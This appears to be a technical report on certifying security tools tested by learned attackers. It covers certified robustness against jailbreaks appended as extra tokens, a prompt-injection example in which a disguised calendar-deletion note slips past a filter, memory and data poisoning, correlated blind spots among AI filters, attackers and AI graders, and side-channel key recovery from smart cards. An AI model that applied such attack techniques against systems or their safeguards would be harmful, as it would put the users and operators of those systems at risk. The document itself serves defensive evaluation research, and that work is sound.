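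With a standard malware classifier, Huang and colleagues correctly classified 91 per cent of files with a guarantee against any 128 edits. Each file took about 1,000 runs of the classifier, and the guarantee has a small statistical error because the vote is a sample. A larger radius is hard to reach because, to protect against 1,000 changed bytes, the procedure in the example would have to delete all but about 7 bytes in every 10,000, leaving the classifier very little to judge.

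Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, object that real evasion attacks usually change thousands of bytes. They cut the file into chunks, classify each separately and take a majority vote. Overwriting a block can change only the votes of the chunks it overlaps. If a file has 180 malicious-looking and 120 clean-looking chunks of 1,000 bytes, an attacker must change more than 30 votes to win, so overwriting a single block of up to 29,000 bytes is not enough. Added data is a greater threat. An attacker can win the vote by appending 61 clean-looking chunks, and appending data to a program is easy. Neither guarantee is useful against malware that its author has rewritten and recompiled.

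Formal verification works on the network's equations. The verifier takes a whole region of inputs, calculates layer by layer a set that contains every possible output, and checks that the entire set has the right label. *Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) applied this to malware classifiers that read 2,381 measurements of a file. The networks were tiny, with at most 16 neurons in the hidden layer. For the simplest network, the verifier proved the label correct for 94 per cent of files when each measurement could change by 0.01 per cent of its range, and for 19 per cent when it could change by 0.1 per cent.

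Many of those changes could never occur in a file. For example, one measurement records whether a debug section is present, so it cannot change by a thousandth. When Robinette and colleagues allowed changes only to counts and continuous quantities, 96 per cent of the files still had a proof at 0.1 per cent. The choice of permitted changes mattered far more than which of the two verification programs was used, but neither choice produced a region that resembles the changes a malware author can make.

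Verifiers have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes malware benchmarks whose networks have 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters. Networks that process language remain much harder to verify. The competition's text benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which receive 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from a sentence. The proof covers a box around the numbers for known paraphrases, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. Another benchmark uses transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but these are image models cut down to two or three layers.

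Time is a further limit. On one set of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the leading verifier failed to finish up to 14 per cent of its tasks within 1,000 seconds each. Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 competing programs, though the winner had only one. The researchers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, and a certifier would presumably want them too.

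The erase-and-check filter is much simpler and works with full-size language models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a defense against jailbreaks in which an attacker adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request. The procedure removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit *d*, and runs an ordinary safety filter on every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the safety filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more than *d* tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure blocks any request that the safety filter would have flagged without the added text.

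The guaranteed detection rate therefore equals the underlying filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured this rate at 92 per cent with the language model Llama 2 and 100 per cent with a smaller trained classifier. The second figure comes from 120 test prompts, so by the rule of three the classifier could miss up to 2.5 per cent of similar requests. Checking many versions of a prompt also makes false alarms more likely. With Llama 2 and a limit of 20 tokens, the procedure blocked about 3 per cent of harmless prompts, 30 times the rate allowed in the example claim for an email filter.

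The running time depends heavily on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If they can be scattered anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination. With the small classifier, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker rewrites the request in new words, because there are no added tokens to remove. It also does not apply to the dry note about a new calendar policy, where the whole message is the attack.

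Other guarantees for language-model systems have similar limits. *SMSR* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory, provided the attacker controls no more than a set number of the entries the agent might retrieve. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt. Part of that certificate is derived from a curve fitted to observed attack success rates, so it depends on the attacker. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), finds that certification suits single components such as image encoders, and that current guarantees largely don't cover attacks on a system's instruction-following.

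Threat models for security tools usually limit what an attacker knows and can access, but rarely how many bytes or words the attacker may change. For example, an outsider who can send an email can write anything in it. A proof about 20 added tokens therefore covers only a small part of the possible attacks, though for that part it gives a stronger guarantee than any test result. A laboratory can accept the proof for those attacks, check its assumptions and the accuracy of the underlying filter, and use its own test attacks on everything else.

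## When the attacker, the tool and the grader share blind spots

Test attacks are most informative when the causes of the attacker's misses are unrelated to the causes of the tool's weaknesses. If the attacker and the tool tend to share blind spots, a test that finds no weaknesses is weak evidence of protection. Certification schemes guard against this by keeping the laboratory separate from the vendor. That works reasonably well for human testers, but separate companies can easily end up using closely related models.

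### Separate companies, related models

Standards for checking software define independence in terms of organisations. According to Ghanem, IEEE 1012 requires the checking body to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. A laboratory could meet all three conditions and still fine-tune its attacker from the same open-weight model that the vendor fine-tuned into a prompt-injection filter.

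Ghanem uses the term "shared generative substrate" for everything upstream that two AI systems have in common and that shapes their errors. Training data is the most widely shared part, because nearly all large language models learn from the public internet. Two models may also descend from the same base model, go through similar safety training, or run inside the same software with the same prompts. The method of checking and the standard the checker applies also matter. Switching to another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the base model, but usually leaves much of the data the same. Someone could also deliberately give a filter and its test attacker the same weakness by slipping poisoned text into a public collection that both learn from.

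Outsiders cannot always tell which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. If a laboratory had used one of them to attack a tool built on the other, the test would have looked independent.

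### How a shared weakness escapes the test

Ghanem calculates the cost of shared blind spots with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for programs written by separate teams. In situation *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that a builder creates a flaw and *t*(*x*) the probability that a verifier misses a flaw that is there. Within any one situation, the model treats these as independent chance events. The probability that a flaw is created and escapes is then

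*P*_esc = E[*b*(*X*) *t*(*X*)] = E[*b*(*X*)] E[*t*(*X*)] + Cov(*b*(*X*), *t*(*X*)),

where E is the average over situations, weighted by how often they occur in use. The product of the two averages is the escape probability that independence would predict. The covariance is positive if the verifier tends to miss flaws in the same situations where the builder tends to create them.

Ghanem applies the formula to a model that writes software and another that checks it. Applying it to a security tool and its test attacker is an extension of that case, in which *b* becomes the probability that the tool has a hole and *t* the probability that the attacker overlooks it. Suppose the situations fall into an easy group and a hard one:

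| | Easy situations (90%) | Hard situations (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool has a hole | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| The attacker overlooks a hole | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
| The tool has a hole and the attacker overlooks it | 0.05% | 40% | 4.0% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.74 per cent undetected holes. The true figure is 4.0 per cent, about 5.5 times as many. Ghanem calls this number the coincident-failure ratio:

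ρ = *P*_esc / (*P*_emit × *P*_miss),

where *P*_emit is the builder's flaw rate and *P*_miss the verifier's miss rate on flaws that somebody seeded independently of the builder. A ratio of 1 means independence. The ratio also equals the attacker's miss rate on the tool's own holes divided by its miss rate on the independently seeded ones. In the example, the attacker overlooks 69 per cent of the tool's own holes and 12.5 per cent of the others. A laboratory that checked its attacker only on seeded holes would believe that it finds seven out of eight, when it finds fewer than one in three of the holes that matter.

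This can reverse the choice between two attackers. A weaker attacker that overlooks 20 per cent of holes in easy and hard situations alike has a worse average than the stronger one's 12.5 per cent. But its rate of undetected holes is only 1.2 per cent (20 per cent of 5.9), compared with 4.0 per cent for the stronger one. The averages also understate the danger, because real attackers choose where to attack. An intruder who works out which situations are hard has a 40 per cent chance in each of them of finding a hole that the test missed.

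### Evidence from programs and language models

In the classic test of independence, Knight and Leveson's 1986 *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two universities each wrote the same missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain the result. Some of the students had made the same mistake in geometry, such as forgetting that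 three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using another company's agent helped only a little. Among pairs of failing programs, 65 per cent of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of those from different agents. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

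The earlier result comes from a single specification, but a broader study supports it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. On ordinary tests, 65.9 per cent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the share was 71.8 per cent. This is worrying for a security test because attackers spend much of their time on unusual inputs. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, which suggests that a laboratory gains little variety by giving one attacker model several sets of instructions.

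Language models also agree on wrong answers outside programming. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. There, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8, so most of the agreement above chance remains between models that share neither. Part of it probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Errors of this kind still raise the covariance in the formula above.

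Forecasting provides weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, and even forecasters working independently would show some correlation.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models are more alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models, correcting for how often accurate models agree by chance. (Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions.) The corrected similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy, and Kim and colleagues found the same trend. In the programming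 study, however, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The tasks and measures differ, so both findings may be correct. All these models are also older than those a laboratory would use today. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that upgrading its attacker will make the attacker more or less independent of the tool.

Security products from separate vendors can have common blind spots even without a common model. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) sent 1,599 malware samples to the signature engines of 32 older antivirus products, daily for up to 30 days each. These engines matched known patterns and had not learned from shared text. After the six worst engines were dropped, the remaining 26 each missed fewer than one in ten samples. Yet as many as 14 of them missed the same sample on the same day, which would almost never happen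 if engines with such low failure rates failed independently.

Nobody seems to have measured the coincident-failure ratio between an AI-based security tool and a learned attacker. Ghanem describes the broader claim, that models which build, defend and test software will fail together, as a hypothesis. There is reason to expect the opposite for some attackers. In work by Demontis and colleagues that Ghanem cites, attacks optimised against one classifier transferred to others to the extent that the models were similar. An attacker that prepares on a model similar to the tool may therefore find more working attacks than one that prepares on an unrelated model. Both effects probably exist. A similar model is useful for testing an attack that somebody has already thought of, but the similarity doesn't help the attacker discover a kind of attack that both models miss.

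### Training against the certification attacker

A tool and an attacker with no common ancestry can become dependent if the vendor trains the tool against that attacker. Suppose the vendor in the example obtains the laboratory's attacker and repairs every hole it finds. The share of situations with a hole falls from 5.9 to 4.0 per cent, a real improvement of about a third. If the attacker searches the same way again and misses the same holes, it finds none, and the tool gets a perfect test result with two thirds of its original holes still there. The coincident-failure ratio rises to 8, because the attacker now misses all the tool's own holes and still misses 12.5 per cent of the others.

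The effect is usually less extreme, because an attacker whose search varies between runs would find some of the remaining holes. It can occur without any dishonesty. Vendors have good reason to train against the strongest attacker they can get, and OpenAI trains against its own. But it is a mistake to count that attacker's later failures as independent evidence. The same problem applies to the CAGE defenders that had learned the behavior of one red agent.

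Test attacks can also influence products less directly. Bishop and colleagues submitted their samples through VirusTotal, a scanning service that passes submissions to antivirus vendors. They acknowledge that this affects how well the engines later detect the samples. A laboratory that sends its attacks through a vendor's live product runs the same risk, since the vendor may well log the attacks and train on them.

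Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set of 200 entry tests, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. A related problem arises if one certification attacker tests every product on the market. Vendors will repair the holes it finds, and the products will tend to keep the holes it cannot find. A criminal who discovers one of the remaining holes might be able to use it against many certified products at once.

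The obvious remedy is to test with a held-out attacker that the vendor has never seen. Ghanem similarly advises laboratories to treat the known flaws used to measure independence as sensitive and rotate them, because an adversary could learn them and optimise against them. But an attacker's methods cannot stay secret indefinitely, because a vendor needs the details of a successful attack to repair the hole. One workable arrangement is to share everything from a development attacker and keep another for the final test. Once the vendor has seen what the final attacker found, the laboratory needs a new one for the retest. The replacement should also differ in its base model, starting examples and permitted actions, because a secret copy of the attacker that the vendor trained against would mostly search the same places.

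### Graders that make the same mistakes

The grader is often a language model too, and its errors may correlate with those of the tool or the attacker. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accurate models also tend to resemble accurate judges, but the relationship remained significant for every judge after the team controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 to 41 per cent.

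Kim and colleagues describe how an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The judge therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also marks down models for correct answers that it would have gotten wrong.

In a security test, a grader related to the tool can make the tool look stronger than it is. In the earlier example, a dry note tells an agent to delete a calendar file under a new company policy, and the filter lets it through because it reads like ordinary office business. A grader built on the same model may also classify the deletion as ordinary and record a failed attack. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, all because the tool classified them as normal work. The grader recognises 95 per cent of the obvious harms that the laboratory used to check it, but only 30 per cent of these 20 successes,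 so it reports 6. Correcting for a 95 per cent recognition rate gives an estimated success rate of about 0.6 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent.

A grader related to the attacker can make the tool look weaker or stronger than it is. If both use the same wrong definition of harm, the grader will accept false successes, and the tool will look weaker. The tool can look stronger if the grader misses unintended damage. For example, an attacker may fail to forward an email but cause a password to be written to a log file. A grader with the same narrow focus may check only whether the email was forwarded and miss the password.

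Showing a grader the tool's own account of events can add to the problem. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured a similar effect in programming. The researchers collected faulty programs written by five language models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written without seeing the faulty code caught 25 per cent of the faults, compared with 14 per cent for tests written after seeing it. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to find. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. The models had apparently taken the code's mistakes as a guide to what the program should do. A grader that reads an agent's explanation for deleting a file may similarly accept the explanation.

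The attacker can still have inside access, because it uses that access to look for a route to a harm that the threat model has already defined. The grader has to decide whether harm occurred, so it should see the outcome and the written definition of harm before any explanation, and preferably see no explanation at all.

Deterministic checks avoid most of this dependence. A short program can establish whether the file is gone, whether an email reached an outside address or whether the modified malware still runs, and it shares no training data with the tool. Ghanem prefers such checks to learned ones wherever they exist, but identifies coverage as their weakness. They detect only the harms they were written to detect and cannot determine whether the user would have wanted the file deleted. For cases these checks cannot settle, people should review a random sample of attempts, including those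 the grader recorded as failures. Laboratories tend to check the recorded successes, because a false success is embarrassing and a vendor will dispute it, but missed successes are the more serious error for a certificate.

### Different models and human testers

Adding attackers from other model families helps, even though their errors overlap. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, voting among three agent-written programs reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the gain that independent errors would have allowed, but only 24 per cent when all five programs came from one model. The antivirus results were more encouraging. None of the 26 engines caught every sample on every day, but about a quarter of all pairs and 99.9 per cent of groups of ten did.

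The antivirus case is the better comparison for attackers, because a single success exposes a hole and no majority has to agree. How much a second attacker adds depends mainly on where it is strong. In the worked example, adding an attacker with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first reduces undetected holes from 4.0 to 3.2 per cent, assuming the two succeed or fail independently within each situation. Adding the weaker attacker, which overlooks 20 per cent of holes everywhere, reduces them to 0.8 per cent. A laboratory that can afford two attackers should therefore choose a second whose strengths and weaknesses differ from the first's. It should measure those differences, because the company name is a poor guide to them.

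Human testers are an obvious way to add diversity, but people share blind spots too. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. For programs written by coding agents, the ratio was 3.7. The comparison is not very firm, because the ratio depends heavily on which programs are pooled. For the 13 agent-written programs in Pascal, the language the students used, it was 155.

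Ghanem replies that human testers do not need to be independent of one another, as long as they don't overlook the same holes as the machine under test. There is some evidence that people and machines miss different things. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that errors in model-written programs cluster tightly while human errors are widely spread, and that tests written by models often fail to catch human bugs. If this holds for security tools, a learned attacker may be worst at finding holes in the parts that people wrote, such as permission rules and the code around the model. A human crowd also beat the automated search of Nasr and colleagues, which is consistent with this difference, although that comparison did not measure covariance.

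Human testers can also easily lose their independence. A tester who first reads the learned attacker's log will probably start from its ideas and trust its conclusions about what is secure. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, citing experiments in which this order reduced over-reliance. Testers should therefore plan and try their own attacks before they receive the log. They will repeat some of the machine's work, but the laboratory needs that overlap to estimate how many weaknesses both have missed.

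None of these remedies fixes an omission in the security claim. If the threat model leaves out attacks that build up over several sessions, every attacker, human or AI, will skip them, and every grader will treat the result as complete. Ghanem therefore reserves decisions about the specification for the people who are accountable for the system. This suggests that someone outside the test team should review the claim before testing starts.

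A laboratory can estimate the coincident-failure ratio for its own attacker by comparing how often the attacker misses the tool's real holes, found through human testers and incident reports, with how often it misses independently planted ones. Suppose the attacker isn't told about 30 known real holes and misses 18 of them, or 60 per cent. If it misses 12.5 per cent of the planted holes, the ratio is 60/12.5, or 4.8. With only 30 real holes, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.4 to 6.0, even if the planted rate is known exactly. The estimate also leaves out holes that neither testers nor incident reports have revealed, and the attacker may miss even more of those. Ghanem recommends a separate estimate for each class of flaw and a new one whenever either side changes its model, so a vendor that updates its filter monthly would need a fresh set of known holes almost as often.

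## How smart card certification already uses learned attackers

Laboratories that certify smart cards already attack them with trained models under written rules. The target is a chip that guards a secret key, such as the one in a bank card or passport. This is much simpler than a prompt-injection filter, but smart card testing is the closest working precedent for certification with a learned attacker. Researchers in this field have also thought harder than most about what to conclude from a failed attack.

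### How a trained model reads a key

A chip's power use and the radiation it gives off change slightly with the numbers it is processing. A side-channel attack uses these changes to work out the secret key. The attacker uses an oscilloscope to record the chip's power use while it encrypts something. This recording is called a trace. A single trace is usually noisy, so the attacker may need thousands. The attacker can work out the key one byte at a time. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, which leaves 4,096 candidates to compare instead of 2¹²⁸.

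The strongest attacks begin with a training phase called profiling. The attacker needs a copy of the chip whose key they know or can choose. They record traces from it, fit a model that predicts from a trace which value the chip was handling, and then use the model on the target. A template attack assumes that the measurements for each value follow a bell curve and estimates its centre and spread, whereas a neural network learns from the raw traces without that assumption. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which contains the rules for scoring such attacks from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, warns that machine-learning attacks can defeat protected chips that resist attacks without profiling.

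Because the laboratory knows the key, it can easily check whether an attack recovered it and how close a failed attempt came. It is harder to explain why an attack succeeded. Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) point out that deep learning works as a black box, which makes it less useful to evaluators, who must understand an attack to prevent it. In a survey from the same year, the three researchers also found it difficult to reproduce published deep-learning attacks in full. A laboratory that fails to break a chip with a published method may therefore not have reproduced the method correctly.

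### Scoring the effort of an attack

A Common Criteria evaluation includes a vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. It has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The product has to resist basic attackers at level 1 and attackers with high attack potential at level 5. These levels are separate from the better-known evaluation assurance levels, EAL 1 to 7, which describe how rigorously the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, so a higher EAL does not by itself mean a more secure product.

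Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack takes. For smart cards, the laboratory scores two phases, identification and exploitation, and adds the scores. Identification is the work of finding the attack, showing that it succeeds and writing instructions for it. Exploitation is the work someone else does to repeat the attack on another chip using those instructions.

Suppose a laboratory trains a neural network on a chip with a known key, then uses the network to help recover an ordinary chip's key within a day. The points in this example come from ENISA's tables.

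| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Number of chips | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Chip with a known key | Sensitive: 5 | Not applicable |
| Total | 18 | 9 |

The sum is 27. A score of 25 to 30 means the chip resists attackers of moderate potential. Level 5 requires at least 31, so this chip fails at that level.

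The laboratory must also score the attack as carried out by a criminal without the special chip. That version might score 29 if it takes longer and needs an expert in both phases. The lower score counts, so the result stays at 27. But if the attack is impossible without the special chip, the laboratory discards it, provided that such chips are not publicly available and the vendor formally asserts that users cannot reach the function in question on devices in the field. In that case, a network that reads the key every time in the laboratory may have no effect on the certificate.

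This rule is sensible because outsiders cannot use an attack they cannot train, but it depends on the laboratory's judgement of what outsiders can do. ENISA requires a check for "sibling products", similar chips on sale with fewer protections, on which an attacker could train instead. Some neural attacks need no training chip. Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* reports breaking the reference implementation of a newer encryption method without a copy of the device. A reference implementation is presumably easier to break than a hardened product, but the result makes it riskier to assume that attackers need a copy.

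On this scale, a high-end graphics card counts as standard equipment, worth 1 point for identification and 2 for exploitation, so the computing power for a modest network adds very little to the score. The certification body also sets a date after which the effort of inventing a new technique earns no further points, so the same attack on the same chip can score lower once the technique is established.

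ENISA suggests that laboratories spend about three person-months on attack testing for a new chip, and evaluators may estimate how long a full attack would take instead of completing it. They must base the estimate on measurements rather than intuition or a lucky success. The vendor can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if the vendor and the laboratory cannot agree. ENISA has listed version 2 of these rules as applicable since December 2025.

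### The experts' list of attacks

An expert group, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), decides which attacks a laboratory has to consider. Its members include chip and card makers, laboratories and certification bodies. They maintain the scoring method and a confidential description of the relevant attacks, which they update as new ones appear. ENISA publishes only an outline of the attacks. The laboratory picks the relevant attacks that suit the product, with the certification body's agreement, and the rules encourage it to look for others.

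Without a common minimum, a vendor could choose the laboratory with the weakest attacker, a problem that would also arise in testing prompt-injection filters. Because of the list, every laboratory has to consider any new technique the group adopts, so two certificates at the same level mean roughly the same thing.

But the committee's list of attacks may be incomplete. In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (2020), Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues objected that the group gives no scientific grounds for including or excluding an attack. They also asked what happens if the best attack combines several methods in a way not yet listed. Some of these researchers worked for the chip maker NXP and the card maker Idemia, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry. Confidentiality makes the criticism harder to answer, because a buyer cannot see which attacks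 the laboratory considered.

### The cheaper test under FIPS 140-3

The US standard for cryptographic products, FIPS 140-3, requires less work from the laboratory. As Azouaoui and colleagues described it in 2020, a laboratory testing an ordinary secret-key cipher uses a statistical test to look for leakage and does not have to attempt an attack. It records traces for a fixed input and for random inputs, and the product passes if the two sets differ by no more than chance would explain.

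A negative result does not prove that there is no leak, just as a learned attacker's failure does not. The size of the smallest leak the test can detect depends on the number of traces. The standard behind the test, ISO/IEC 17825:2016, required 10,000 traces at security level 3 and 100,000 at level 4. The stricter level detects leaks only about three times smaller, because the smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of traces. Azouaoui and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitnall and Oswald, which found that the standard needs more traces for detection to replace attacks.

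Missing a leak matters less when evaluators go on to attack the chip. In a Common Criteria evaluation, they search for leaks only to decide where to attack, and one confirmed attack is enough to reject the security claim even if they overlooked ten other leaks. The conformance test doesn't include attacks, so a missed leak can let an insecure chip reach the market.

### A chip that passed one test and failed another

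The clearest example of the difference is an open-source implementation of AES, the most widely used encryption standard, published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. It is protected by masking, which combines every sensitive value with random numbers so that no single measurement depends on the value alone, and by shuffling, which runs the steps of the calculation in random order. A preliminary assessment found no dependence on the data in up to 100,000 measurements, the number ISO/IEC 17825 required at its strictest level.

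Bronchain and Standaert then gave an attacker the source code, a choice of inputs and, during training, both the key and the random numbers used for the protection, according to Azouaoui and colleagues. The measuring equipment cost a few thousand euros. The attack removed the protections one at a time. It recovered one mask completely and the random order with high probability, which left a much simpler masking scheme to break. With fewer than 2,000 measurements, it placed the correct key among the 2³² most likely candidates, out of 2¹²⁸. A computer that tries a million keys a second can test 2³² keys in about 72 minutes.

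The attack becomes substantially harder if the attacker lacks the source code and the random numbers. Azouaoui and colleagues noted in 2020 that purely black-box methods, including machine learning, seemed unable to identify the separate protections efficiently, though newer networks may do better. Still, a laboratory that had relied on a trained attacker without inside access would probably have reported that the product was strong.

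Azouaoui and colleagues generalize from cases like this to a method called backwards evaluation. The evaluators start with the strongest attacker they can define, who has full documentation, control over keys and inputs, and the ability to switch off protections during training. If this attacker succeeds, they remove one advantage at a time and work out how much harder the attack becomes. This shows what the product's security depends on. In the AES case, it depends heavily on keeping the design and the random numbers secret from the attacker.

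The answer was quite different in a second case, an unprotected implementation of elliptic-curve cryptography. The full attack used 1,600 intermediate values from the calculation. An attacker who knew only which multiplication method the software used could still exploit about 46 per cent of the leakage, and could guess that method from a handful of common ones. Keeping the design secret therefore protected this product very little. Testing only one of the two attackers would not have shown this.

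Azouaoui and colleagues defend starting with the strongest attacker against the usual objection that no criminal has such advantages. They argue that a "practical" attacker is harder to define, because what is practical is partly a matter of opinion and changes over time, while the strongest attacker gives evaluators a stable starting point. This approach can also save money, because evaluators with full access can use simple, well-understood methods and spend less time guessing. They add realistic limits afterwards, when they can tell how much difference each one makes.

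### How much the evaluator's model misses

Even with full access, the attack is only as good as the trained model. *How to Certify the Leakage of a Chip?* (Durvaux, Standaert and Veyrat-Charvillon, 2014) distinguishes two ways the model can fall short. An estimation error means that the model had too few measurements to learn from. An assumption error means that this type of model could not describe the chip's behaviour however long it trained. Either error can make an insecure chip look secure. The paper calls checking for both "leakage certification".

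The first step is to define the quantity that the evaluators want. Let *Y* be the secret value that the chip handles and *L* the measurement. The true probability of a value and a measurement occurring together is *p*(*y*, *l*), and *p*(*y* | *l*) is the probability of the value once the measurement is known. The mutual information

MI = H(*Y*) + Σ *p*(*y*, *l*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *l*)

is the number of bits that one trace reveals about the secret, where H(*Y*) is the attacker's uncertainty beforehand (8 bits for an unknown byte). If a trace reveals at most 0.1 bit, an attacker needs at least 80 traces to learn all 8. Béguinot and Rioul (2025) present bounds that convert mutual information into the difficulty of finding the key, to save laboratories from measuring that difficulty directly.

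Nobody knows *p* for a real chip. The evaluators have a model *m* and can measure only what it extracts, which researchers call the perceived information:

PI = H(*Y*) + Σ *p*(*y*, *l*) log₂ *m*(*y* | *l*).

The average over *p* comes from fresh traces that the model has not seen. The difference between the two quantities is

MI − PI = Σ *p*(*l*) D(*p*(· | *l*) ‖ *m*(· | *l*)) ≥ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the perceived information is a lower bound on the true leakage.

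The bound can be very loose. Suppose the secret is a single bit and each trace indicates the right value 90 per cent of the time. The true leakage is then 0.53 bits per trace. An underconfident model that assigns 70 per cent probability to the indicated value extracts 0.36 bits. An overconfident model that assigns it 99.9 per cent extracts only 0.002 bits, and a laboratory that took this figure for the chip's leakage would wrongly conclude that a very leaky chip leaks almost nothing. A single attacker's success rate against a security tool is likewise only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

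Unusually, this field also has an upper bound on leakage. *Leakage Certification Revisited* (Bronchain, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2019) gave the first quantitative upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, evaluators count how often each measurement occurs with each secret value, then calculate the mutual information as if these frequencies were the true probabilities. This overestimates the leakage on average, because a measurement that occurred only once seems to identify its secret value perfectly. As the number of measurements *N* grows, the average estimate falls towards the true value.

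The bound holds only if the measurements fall into a finite number of bins and the evaluators use the raw frequencies instead of a fitted curve. Even then, it applies to the average over many repeated measurement campaigns, whereas a laboratory usually runs one. Masure, Cassiers and colleagues (2023) showed in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators* that the result of a single campaign is fairly close to the average. By their formula, a campaign of a million measurements gives a result within about 0.12 bits of the average, with 95 per cent confidence.

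The larger difficulty is that the overestimate shrinks slowly as measurements are added. Masure and colleagues proved that its average is at most *BQ*/*N*, where *B* is the number of bins, *Q* the number of secret values and *N* the number of measurements. It is about half of that when *N* is large. *B* grows exponentially with the number of points used on the trace. With 16 secret values and 16 bins per point, reducing the overestimate to 0.01 bits takes roughly 13,000 measurements for one point and more than 50 million for four. Attacks on real chips often use a hundred points or more, so the bound is correct but nearly useless for them.

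Bronchain and colleagues hoped to avoid this by replacing the raw frequencies with a fitted model. They conjectured that an upper bound would still hold for the information that model extracts. Masure and colleagues found a counterexample in simulated leakage from a masked value. They fitted a single bell curve to the measurements for each secret value, although the true distribution had several peaks. Depending on the noise, the supposed upper bound settled at, above or below the perceived information. The bound failed because the model was of the wrong type, which is the error an evaluator most needs to detect.

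Their replacement is the training information, the score a model gets on the same data that trained it. If a model fits its training data as well as its type allows, this score is on average at least as high as the best result any model of that type could achieve on new data. The perceived information cannot exceed that best result, so the two scores bracket it, and under suitable conditions the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. In an experiment on an unprotected AES chip, about 100,000 traces were enough to conclude that a simple linear model could extract less than 0.1 bits per trace. An evaluator could have predicted that number from the first 10,000 traces.

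This procedure detects when an attacker has had too little training, but not when it is the wrong type of attacker. In a simulation of masked software, a neural network could extract more information than simpler models, although it needed at least 100 times as many traces to train. An evaluator who tested only the simpler models would have seen the two numbers converge on a figure that was too low.

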